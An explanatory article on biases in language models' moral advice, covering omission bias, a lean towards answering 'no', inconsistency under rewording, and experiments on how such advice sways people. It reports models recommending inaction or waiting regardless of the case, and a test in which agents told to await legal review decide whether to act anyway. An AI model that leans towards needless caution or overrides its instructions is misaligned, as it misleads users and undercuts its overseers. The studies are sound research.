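Asking only two of the four versions can be misleading. The model in the earlier example mildly preferred helping the roommate, but leaned towards "no" and towards inaction. It said "yes" to leaving the call 25% of the time and to staying on it 45% of the time. These answers would agree 47.5% of the time, and in most of those cases both would favour staying on the call, its less preferred outcome. If the user asked all four questions, the recommendations would all agree only 9% of the time.

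Researchers have extensively tested this kind of reversal as a way to detect bias, but not whether using it improves people's decisions.

The user can also replace "yes" and "no" with named options, such as "stay on the call" and "help my roommate". This removes any preference for the word "no", but not a preference for a position in the list. On opinion questions in *CogBias*, three models chose the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The user can check for this by asking again with the options in the opposite order. Researchers have tested free-form answers and letters in place of "yes" and "no", but none of the experiments described here tested named options as a remedy for omission bias.

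The next step is to compare what the answers recommend, not the words they use. If the advice changes when the question is reworded but the situation stays the same, the wording is the likely cause. If the advice changes only when the default changes, the model may favour inaction, although the user should first consider whether the change of default matters morally.

If no such reason explains the difference, the user should conclude that the model has no stable recommendation. An evaluator who can repeat each question many times may still find a weak preference by averaging over the four versions, because the two biases cancel out if their effects are additive. The model in the example recommends helping the roommate 25%, 95%, 55% and 65% of the time, or 60% on average. This average is useful for describing the model but is a weak basis for advice.

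The best-tested way to improve a single answer is to ask the model for its reasoning before its verdict. This prompt made seven of the eight models tested on OMIT more consistent, but the average model still gave contradictory answers in 28% of the scenarios.

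## How the advice affects the people who ask for it

Cheung and colleagues measured what the models recommended, but not what people did with the recommendations. Maier told Dolan that it was still unclear how much the biases sway people's judgments in practice. In other experiments, AI advice usually changed people's moral judgments, even when they said they would trust a human more.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

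Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used real contradictions in ChatGPT's advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

A week later, they recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each of them one of these answers and either the trolley case or the footbridge case. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that the same text came from a "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 767 who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

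In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read an argument against it, whether or not the advice was attributed to ChatGPT. In the footbridge case, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference, although the advice seemed to have somewhat less influence under its name in the footbridge case (p = 0.054).

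When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own also differed between the two groups, in the direction of the advice each group had read. The advice was assigned at random, so these judgments should have been similar in both groups if people could discount it.

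The researchers excluded the 59% of participants who misremembered the advice or its source, so typical readers may be less affected than these results suggest. No group judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment shows that people who got opposite advice judged differently, but not how much either kind of advice changed their judgments.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. It did not influence every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. Both sources had more influence on people who were more afraid of being wrong, whether or not those people trusted AI.

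### Recommendations without reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover you could get $300 for it online.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice always favoured the altruistic option for one group and the selfish option for the other. On a 100-point scale for what should be done, the group given selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish option than the other group did. Participants rated the adviser as more reliable when they thought it was a philosopher with a PhD instead of ChatGPT, but this didn't make the advice more persuasive.

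The second study tested whether a chatbot loses its influence after giving bad advice. Its 490 participants judged one dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had set up AdviceAI to give useless advice. It told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma and judged that dilemma again. The published estimates imply that selfish advice moved people's answers by about 18 points, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been helpful or absurd.

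That figure is probably higher than it would be for everyday dilemmas in general. Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas for this study because the advice had worked on them in the first study, where it had a significant effect in only three of the six dilemmas.

The third study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. A recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, moved answers 7 points in the recommended direction. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points when good reasons were added. That difference was not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a 3-point benefit. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, moved answers 7 points away from the recommendation.

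Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Alternatively, the bare recommendation may have made people reconsider the appeal of an extra $100, a reason they could easily supply themselves. But Landes and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Krügel's team that used a dilemma about sacrificing someone, and there too a short justification did not make ChatGPT's recommendation more persuasive.

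If people take advice this way, they are unlikely to notice omission bias. Advice to wait or to leave things as they are rarely looks absurd, so most readers would see no reason to reject it.

### AI advice compared with human advice

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared the two kinds of advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in how persuasive they were. The content of the advice mattered more. In the first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to follow the moral rule reliably led more people to follow it, while advice to choose the better consequences had little effect.

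In most dilemmas of this kind, following the rule means doing nothing, so the result may reflect respect for rules or reluctance to act. If people are easier to talk out of acting than into it, a model biased towards inaction would influence them more than one equally biased towards action.

Wolff's second study found that both altruistic and selfish advice affected everyday decisions. In the third, participants received human and AI advice at the same time. They mostly followed the advice when the two advisers agreed. When the advisers disagreed, participants based their decisions on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. In the last study, people made a decision, read the advice and decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first choice if the advice opposed it, especially if that choice had put better consequences above following the rule.

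The effect of a model's bias towards altruism on people is less clear. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites an experiment by Dimant (2026) in which AI advice to be generous increased generosity, with no evidence that selfish advice reduced it. Landes and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in their second study, where selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. One reason may be that people already favoured the altruistic option, which left less room for altruistic advice to change their answers. In the third study, people's first answers averaged 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

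### How people rate the advice

People often rate AI moral advice highly when they don't know where it comes from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

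In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used dilemmas from the same column and gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that style would not reveal which advice was GPT-4's. When the source was hidden, people preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of direct comparisons. A small panel of ethicists and clergy preferred it in 55.5%, but that preference could be due to chance.

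In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said, without having seen any advice, that they would rather get it from a human expert than from an AI. When participants could read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, and without labels 46.3% did. Meincke and colleagues attribute the first drop to seeing how good the AI advice was. But some of that drop may have come from a change in the question, which was first about whose advice people would prefer to get and then about which advice was more useful.

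Good writing may account for some of the high ratings. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes the result to style.

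People's agreement with an answer is also related to who they think wrote it. *A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which 230 people read answers to dilemmas from humans or from two older models of the GPT-3.5 family, guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. But in dilemmas like the footbridge case, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. They guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other.

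Participants guessed the source of the advice, so their opinion of the advice could have influenced their guess, rather than the reverse. For example, someone who dislikes a cold calculation of lives saved may conclude that a machine wrote it. Krügel's and Landes's teams avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random, and found that the AI label made little or no difference to how persuasive the advice was.

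The raters saw only one version of each dilemma, so their high ratings don't show that the advice is free of omission bias or yes–no bias.

### What a biased adviser would do

Omission bias and yes–no bias would affect a large group of users differently. Suppose that 1,000 people each have to choose between acting and doing nothing, and that 500 of them would act without advice. One in five does whatever a chatbot recommends, and the rest ignore it. (All these numbers are invented.)

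One chatbot has an omission bias and recommends acting only 20% of the time, however people phrase the question. Of the 200 people who follow its advice, 40 act instead of 100, so the total falls from 500 to 440. A second chatbot has no preference for inaction but answers "no" 80% of the time. It therefore recommends acting 20% of the time when asked "Should I do it?" and 80% of the time when asked "Should I leave it?"

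| What people ask | Number who act: chatbot with omission bias | Number who act: chatbot that favours "no" |
|---|---|---|
| everyone asks whether to act | 440 | 440 |
| nine in ten ask whether to act | 440 | 452 |
| half ask each question | 440 | 500 |
| everyone asks whether to do nothing | 440 | 560 |

In the third row, 44% of the people who asked the second chatbot whether to act then acted, compared with 56% of those who asked whether to do nothing. A researcher who looked only at the total, which is still 500, would miss this effect.

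The second row may be closer to real life. Someone wondering about a friend's behaviour seems more likely to ask "Should I confront her?" than "Should I say nothing?" If people mostly ask whether they should act, a bias towards "no" would discourage action almost as much as an omission bias. None of these experiments measured how people phrase their questions.

The table also assumes that people's wording is unrelated to what they would have done without advice. If people tend to ask about the option they already favour, a chatbot that usually says "no" will oppose most of them, whichever way they lean. Wolff's last study suggests that it is opposing advice that changes decisions. The chatbot could then change many people's minds in both directions, again with little effect on the total.

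An omission bias doesn't cancel out in this way, and a popular chatbot can spread it much further than an overcautious friend could. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites a figure of about a billion user messages a day and argues that any moral leaning in ChatGPT could systematically affect society's morality. Using several chatbots might not help much if most of them lean the same way. People also already have some omission bias, which such advice would reinforce.

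### The closest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have given people advice from a model with a measured omission or yes–no bias and compared their decisions with those of people who got unbiased advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest for omission bias in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences, and 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one or the other.

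Afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based reasoning than those who had talked to the other chatbot. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.53. Those who had talked to the other chatbot scored higher on cost–benefit reasoning, by 0.98 at first and 0.73 two weeks later. People were therefore not generally harder to persuade towards cost–benefit reasoning, although they had been in Wolff's first study. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so memory could explain some of the lasting effect.

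In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone, then considered 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's commitment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no significant effect of this kind. They attribute the difference to omission bias, because rejecting a new policy leaves things as they are.

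The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. In these dilemmas, following the rule always meant refusing to do something harmful, so the score for rule-based reasoning may partly measure a preference for inaction. All 11 policies were also new. Asking about repealing existing policies would have shown whether people were avoiding change or objecting to the policies themselves. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but not commitment to rules, so other differences between people could explain why those more committed to rules liked the policies less.

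Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment comes closest to testing the effect of yes–no bias, because ChatGPT's contradictory answers came from differently worded questions. But the participants didn't ask the questions themselves, and the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of answers for and against. A direct test would let people put a dilemma to a chatbot in their own words, randomly vary what happens if they do nothing, and include a group that decides without advice. It would also need choices with real consequences, because participants in these dilemma experiments only judged stories.

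## Principled reasoning or a trained manner

Cheung and colleagues doubt that a chatbot's moral advice rests on a principle, though people who follow it may assume so. According to Dolan, they warn that the models' altruism may not reflect deep moral reasoning. A sceptic can support this view by pointing to the models' inconsistency, the origin of the biases in training, or how easily the models' generosity changes. The inconsistency is strong evidence about yes–no bias but much weaker evidence about omission bias.

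### What "principled" means here

A moral principle makes a verdict depend on certain features of a situation. If the principle is that people should keep their promises, it matters whether someone made a promise, but not what day of the week it is. Advice is principled, in the sense used here, if the verdict stays the same whenever the features relevant to the principle are the same.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, require much the same of what they call a coherent policy. They add that the verdict must respond when a relevant feature changes. A chatbot that told everyone to stay on the call, even with the roommate unconscious on the floor, would be stable but fail this requirement. Libert and colleagues do not ask which principle is right, so a model could pass by following one that most people reject.

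Inconsistent moral advice is evidence against principled reasoning, but consistency alone does not establish it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance, what a model does in a concrete case, and moral competence, the underlying ability. An observer may be unable to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, which they call the facsimile problem.

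The rival hypothesis is that training taught the models a manner, a habit of giving answers that sound helpful and harmless to raters. Training could also teach a principle, so both hypotheses are consistent with the answers coming from training. They differ in what they say the answers depend on.

### The argument from inconsistency

Applied to yes–no bias, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a moral principle produced a model's advice, the advice would stay the same as long as the features that the principle counts stayed the same.
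2. No moral principle counts which option the word "no" stands for.
3. Some models change their advice when "no" comes to stand for the other option.
4. So a moral principle did not produce the advice that changed.

Probably no serious moral theory would reject the second step. The third is true of most of the 2024 models that Cheung and colleagues tested. But Huang found almost no lean towards "no" in several newer models, so the argument does not apply to them.

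The first step is the weakest, because people with firm principles also make mistakes. Suppose someone has a settled view but slips at random on a share e of all questions. The view requires "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other, so a slip on just one wording makes both answers "no" or both "yes", each with probability e(1 − e). If e is 0.1, 9% of the pairs of answers will be both "no" and 9% both "yes". Random slips therefore cannot produce answers as lopsided as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said "yes" to only about 5% of questions in one of Huang's tests.

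People, including moral philosophers, also make lopsided mistakes. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway laypeople's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes how researchers soon tested this "expertise defense" directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some pairs contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer your own. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

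The same researchers tried to eliminate the order effect in a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Participants rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Across both groups, participants gave diverting the trolley an average rating of 3.2 if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they had just judged a case of pushing or dropping someone into the trolley's path. The researchers made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider other ways of describing the case. Neither the delay and instructions nor expertise in these dilemmas detectably reduced the order effect.

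These order effects may arise partly because people try to be consistent. Those who have just condemned pushing a man may feel they should also judge diverting the trolley more harshly. A model that gets each question in a separate conversation has no earlier answer to be consistent with, so its reversals need another explanation.

That excuse does not apply to the study's wording effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers seeing such a case for the first time, 79% chose the gamble when the text said how many people would "die", and 32% when it said how many would "be saved". Because the wording was assigned at random, it must have determined the answers of at least 47% of these philosophers. For comparison, the largest yes–no gap that 404 Media reports in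 the models' answers to the Reddit conflicts is 33.7 points.

The two numbers come from different tasks, and the philosophers have a possible defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option more attractive. But if they did, the wording should have had the same effect in the next scenario, where the answers moved closer to an even split.

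Inconsistency on this scale shows that something other than a principle decided some of the answers. It does not show that a respondent has no principles, unless we would say the same of ethics professors. For a model with a gap of 33.7 points, something other than a principle decided at least a third of the answers. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, it decided nearly all the answers to Huang's questions.

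### Inconsistency beyond "yes" and "no"

A model might avoid yes–no bias and still fail in other ways. Libert and colleagues put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated decisions. In one, a monitoring agent at an industrial site detects a leak. It has been instructed to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each story that kept every number and morally relevant fact, varied the severity across five levels, and ran each combination 100 times.

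No model was coherent across all three stories. Paraphrasing alone shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, so at least one model almost always acted under one wording of a situation and almost never under another. That is the most extreme case, and it doesn't show how large the typical shift was.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit a single ranking of values. A model that weighs values against each other should not judge harming someone worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than desecration, and desecration worse than harming someone, because no ranking fits all three judgments. GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 compared violations of seven values two at a time, with reasoning switched off. Each model did this for six sets of stories in both orders, which gave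 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the option that the model favoured in every pair. The model favoured that option at least 90% of the time in only 8.

Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because swapping two nearly tied values would count as a change. But some changes were large. In one set of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least serious with the order reversed.

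Averages can hide all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking did not match any of the individual sets. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen:

| Judgment | First set | Second set | Average |
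|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model mostly judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its judgments form a circle. In the second set, the circle runs in the opposite direction. Averaging the two sets nevertheless produces a ranking of A, B and C that the model's judgments don't show in either set. Researchers looking for a principle therefore have to check each version of a question before averaging.

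### Could inaction be the principle?

The argument is weaker against omission bias because its second step can fail. Under some principles, it matters whether an option is an action. Someone who believes in leaving events alone would answer "no" in both versions of the injured deer story, because the verdict is "do not intervene" each time, even though the outcomes differ. The test by Libert and colleagues allows for this view, since a model that consistently leaves things as they are gets the full score for decisiveness.

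The models do not follow a strict principle of this kind. On OMIT, every consistent pair of answers includes one recommendation to intervene, so a model that followed a rule of never intervening would give no consistent pairs. Even Gemma 3 12B, the most passive model, gave consistent answers in 44% of the scenarios.

The models' answers better fit a weaker principle, that one should not intervene unless the case for doing so is clear. Under this principle, models would answer "no" twice mainly in close cases, and they did show the most omission bias on the dilemmas that divided the simulated philosophers. But a slight habit of saying "no" would produce the same pattern.

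One way to tell principled caution from a trained manner is to ask what the caution is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent irreversible harm, the model should tell the friend who is about to kill the deer to stop, because a death cannot be undone and a delay usually can, yet answering "no" allows the death. Concern about interfering with someone's body does not explain an example from Lee and colleagues, in which a model would let surgery go ahead if it was already scheduled but would not arrange it otherwise. The operation is equally invasive in both cases. Deference to whoever scheduled the surgery could explain the difference, but that is a principle about other people's judgment, and it would not apply where the default came about by accident.

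The reasons models write down don't establish whether they are reasoning from principle or repeating a trained manner either. Samway and colleagues identified 16 kinds of rationale in about 100 model answers to trolley problems, some based on consequences and some on duties, so a respectable reason is available for almost any verdict. In Lee and colleagues' check of step-by-step reasoning, models named a moral theory or a principle of medical ethics in 38% of the cases that became consistent and in 44% of those that merely switched from omission bias to action bias.

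If models held a principle about acts and omissions, they should also apply it when they judge other people. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In one of its ten stories, an architect called Noor renovates a park, temporarily depriving residents of a place they love. In the omission version, a colleague is about to renovate the park and Noor does not stop them. The stories also varied in whether the harm was a means to the good result or a side effect, and in whether it would have happened anyway.

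Both models judged harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when someone could have avoided it. Neither clearly distinguished harm by action from harm by omission. The models seemed to apply one well-known moral distinction but not the one a principle of non-interference would need.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the 100 human participants did not judge acts more harshly than omissions either, and their ratings leaned slightly the other way. Experiments with people have usually found a difference, so the harms in these stories may have been too mild to produce one. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are also older than the models in Cheung and colleagues' journal paper.

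### Condemning an act and helping with it

More recent evidence is mixed. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 condemned harmless but taboo actions slightly less than people do and were less inclined to have someone prevent them. This is consistent with a preference for not interfering, but the models may also have seen less reason to prevent the actions because they judged them less wrong.

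In a second study, the researchers asked GPT-5 to help carry out such acts. It consistently condemned them but often helped anyway. It always refused control requests with a stated malicious purpose.

Respect for other people's choices is a principle, and it could explain part of the gap between GPT-5's judgments and its actions. Many people would say that eating a dead pet is wrong and also that it is none of their business, and GPT-5 may have not stood in the way for the same reason. It is less clear that this principle explains active help, since a person who really thinks an act is wrong can usually decline to take part in it. That part of the gap still seems to count strongly against principled reasoning, because a principle should guide what someone does as well as what they say.

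The refusals in the control case fit either hypothesis. A principle against helping someone do harm would produce them, and so would safety training that covers malicious requests but not requests about dead dogs. Requests that would cause serious harm but don't sound malicious would distinguish the two hypotheses.

### The argument from origin

Another argument is that the biases are not principled because fine-tuning produced them, and a disposition trained into a model is not a moral principle. The comparison of Llama versions suggests that fine-tuning did produce them. That evidence comes from one family of models, but we can assume for the sake of argument that the finding holds generally.

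The second premise would disqualify almost everyone's principles. Parents, teachers and friends train children with praise and blame, and most adults could not say when they adopted their principles. The premise would also disqualify the models' good advice. A model that refuses to help a poisoner learned to refuse in training, and people don't think less of the refusal for that.

The origin still matters in a more limited way. Suppose raters prefer cautious advice because it sounds responsible. Training on their ratings would then make a model advise caution whether or not it is right in the case at hand. A user told to "wait and see" would be hearing the raters' preference, which is not evidence that waiting is correct, even in cases where it is.

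Maier similarly told Dolan that asking people how good a model's answers seem is not enough to detect or avoid these biases, and that developers also need methods from psychology that test for inconsistent answers.

The origin also suggests looking for failures in cases where the cautious-sounding option causes harm. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has learned only to sound harmless will agree on most ordinary questions, but they will disagree in these cases. Similarly, a child who has learned not to interrupt adults may understand the reason for the rule or may only have formed a habit, and nobody can tell which until there is a good reason to interrupt, such as a kitchen fire.

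Training seems to have given models plenty of moral knowledge. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis should consider. Earlier researchers had scored models' discussions of the dilemmas against these checklists, but Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, while its ordinary answers covered 71%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that sceptics have underestimated the models.

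The gap between checklists and answers is even larger for small models. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the points in its checklists but only 54% in its answers. Its checklists covered nearly as many points as those of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that listing considerations is fairly easy, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers had left out, which gave them more chances of a match. Llama 3.1 8B also showed omission bias on almost half of the OMIT scenarios.

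Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish between finding the relevant considerations, weighing them, and making a recommendation that fits the result. Omission bias and yes–no bias arise in the second or third step. Both sides could therefore be right, because a model could identify what matters in a dilemma and still change its recommendation with the wording of the question.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds another skill to the list, recognising when information is missing. Tests that force a "yes" or "no" cannot measure this skill, because a model that would have asked how serious the roommate's trouble is has to pick an answer instead.

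### The argument from fragile altruism

The models' generosity is open to a similar objection. Someone committed to the good of others would stay committed when the payoffs, the stakes or the amount of reasoning changed, but models become less generous. GPT-4o, for example, contributed to a public good far less often when it reasoned step by step first.

People's generosity varies too, often for good reasons. In the Indian villages where economists ran the ultimatum game, half of the largest sum was worth about 800 hours' wages. A person can sincerely believe in sharing and still give away a smaller share of a sum that large. Under most principles of generosity, the cost to the giver matters, so the size of the stakes does too.

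Such a principle rules out erratic change. Libert and colleagues call this requirement monotonicity. If only one morally relevant quantity increases, the verdict may stay the same, shift steadily or flip at some point, but it should not swing back and forth. A model that gives less as giving becomes more expensive meets this requirement, but one that gives half at 20 rupees, nothing at 200 and half at 2,000 does not.

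Principled generosity should also not depend on irrelevant details. In the rupee experiment, repeating one of the instructions raised most models' offers, even though the money and the other player stayed the same. This is better evidence against a commitment to generosity than any effect of the stakes.

The effect of added reasoning is harder to classify. Thinking longer can bring neglected facts to mind, though it doesn't change the facts themselves. It also changes people's verdicts. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, 39% of the participants who had to reflect gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. The drop in GPT-4o's contributions fits two explanations. The model may have noticed a good reason to keep its money, in which case its earlier generosity was a first impression that it revised. Or the reasoning steps may merely have made the game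 look like an exercise in maximising payoffs, in which case they distorted its decision.

### What models say about sacrifice and harm

If models gave altruistic advice on principle, they might be expected to endorse that principle when asked directly. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 chat models from 2023 and 2024 a questionnaire that psychologists had developed for people. Five of its statements measure impartial concern, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if it could do much good elsewhere. Four others measure acceptance of harm as a means, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more lives overall.

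The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7 after some reasoning. To cancel out preferences for particular numbers or positions, Marraffini and colleagues used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and repeated each ten times. A model that always answered "7" would average 4, but its answers would vary widely. The researchers discarded 5 of their 30 averages because the answers varied too much, using a cut-off they chose by eye.

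| Respondent | Impartial concern | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour impartial concern and reject harm as a means. The finding on impartial concern holds mainly for the smaller models. GPT-4 scored almost the same as people on it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored significantly lower. The researchers got similar results with 90 new statements, but they tested those only on nine models with publicly available weights, which did not include these three.

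The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* covered GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, close relatives of the larger models in the table. If models of that generation recommended sacrifice more often than people did, the reason was apparently not that they agreed more strongly that sacrifice is a duty. Their advice and answers can still be consistent, since a friend can recommend donating a bonus without thinking it wrong to keep the money. But the larger models' own answers give little support to a duty of impartial concern, which would be the most obvious principle behind the advice.

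Their rejection of harm as a means is more uniform, and it could justify inaction in the footbridge case, though not in the roommate's.

Marraffini and colleagues call the models' combination of views an "artificial" morality because it matches the views of neither laypeople nor philosophers of any particular school. The combination can still be coherent, since someone can believe both that we owe a great deal to strangers and that we may never harm one person to benefit others. The comparison with people therefore cannot show that the models lack principles.

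### Would removing the biases help?

Removing these biases from a model would not necessarily make it reason from principle. Dentella and colleagues argue a related point, that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction drives on, but neither driving on nor turning is neutral, so whoever corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do.

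The injured deer raises the same problem. If a model answers "no" to both versions of the question, a developer can fix the inconsistency by making it favour a quick death in both or spare the deer in both. Either fix produces a perfect consistency score, so the score can't be used to decide which is better. Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to yes–no bias, and here too the developer has to choose between the call and the roommate.

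They also argue that some biases are useful shortcuts whose value depends on the situation. This is plausible for caution, since there is reason for a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel to hesitate before recommending a drastic step. It is much less plausible for a preference for the word "no", which favours the drastic step when the user phrases the question so that "no" means taking it.

Consistent answers would not show that a principle had replaced the habit, either. A developer could train a model on thousands of paired dilemmas until its answers matched, but the model might have learned only to recognise such pairs. A model that applied a principle would differ from one that recognised pairs mainly in situations the training did not cover.

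| Test | If a moral principle produces the advice | If a trained manner produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the options that "yes" and "no" stand for | The advice stays the same, apart from slips in both directions. | The advice moves towards whichever option the favoured word stands for. |
| Reverse what happens by default | The model favours the same outcome, or favours inaction for a reason that also explains its other verdicts. | The model favours whichever option sounds more cautious. |
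| Make the cautious-sounding option the harmful one | The model recommends against it. | The model still recommends it unless the prompt spells out the harm. |
| Raise the cost of helping step by step | Help declines steadily or stops at some point. | Help rises and falls with the wording and format of the prompt. |
| Ask for a principle, then present new cases | The verdicts follow the stated principle. | The stated principle changes to suit each verdict. |
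| Ask the model to act on its judgment | It acts accordingly, or another principle explains why not. | It acts accordingly only in the kinds of cases that its training covered. |
| Retrain the model to sound bolder, without new moral content | Its tone changes and its verdicts stay the same. | Its verdicts change along with its tone. |
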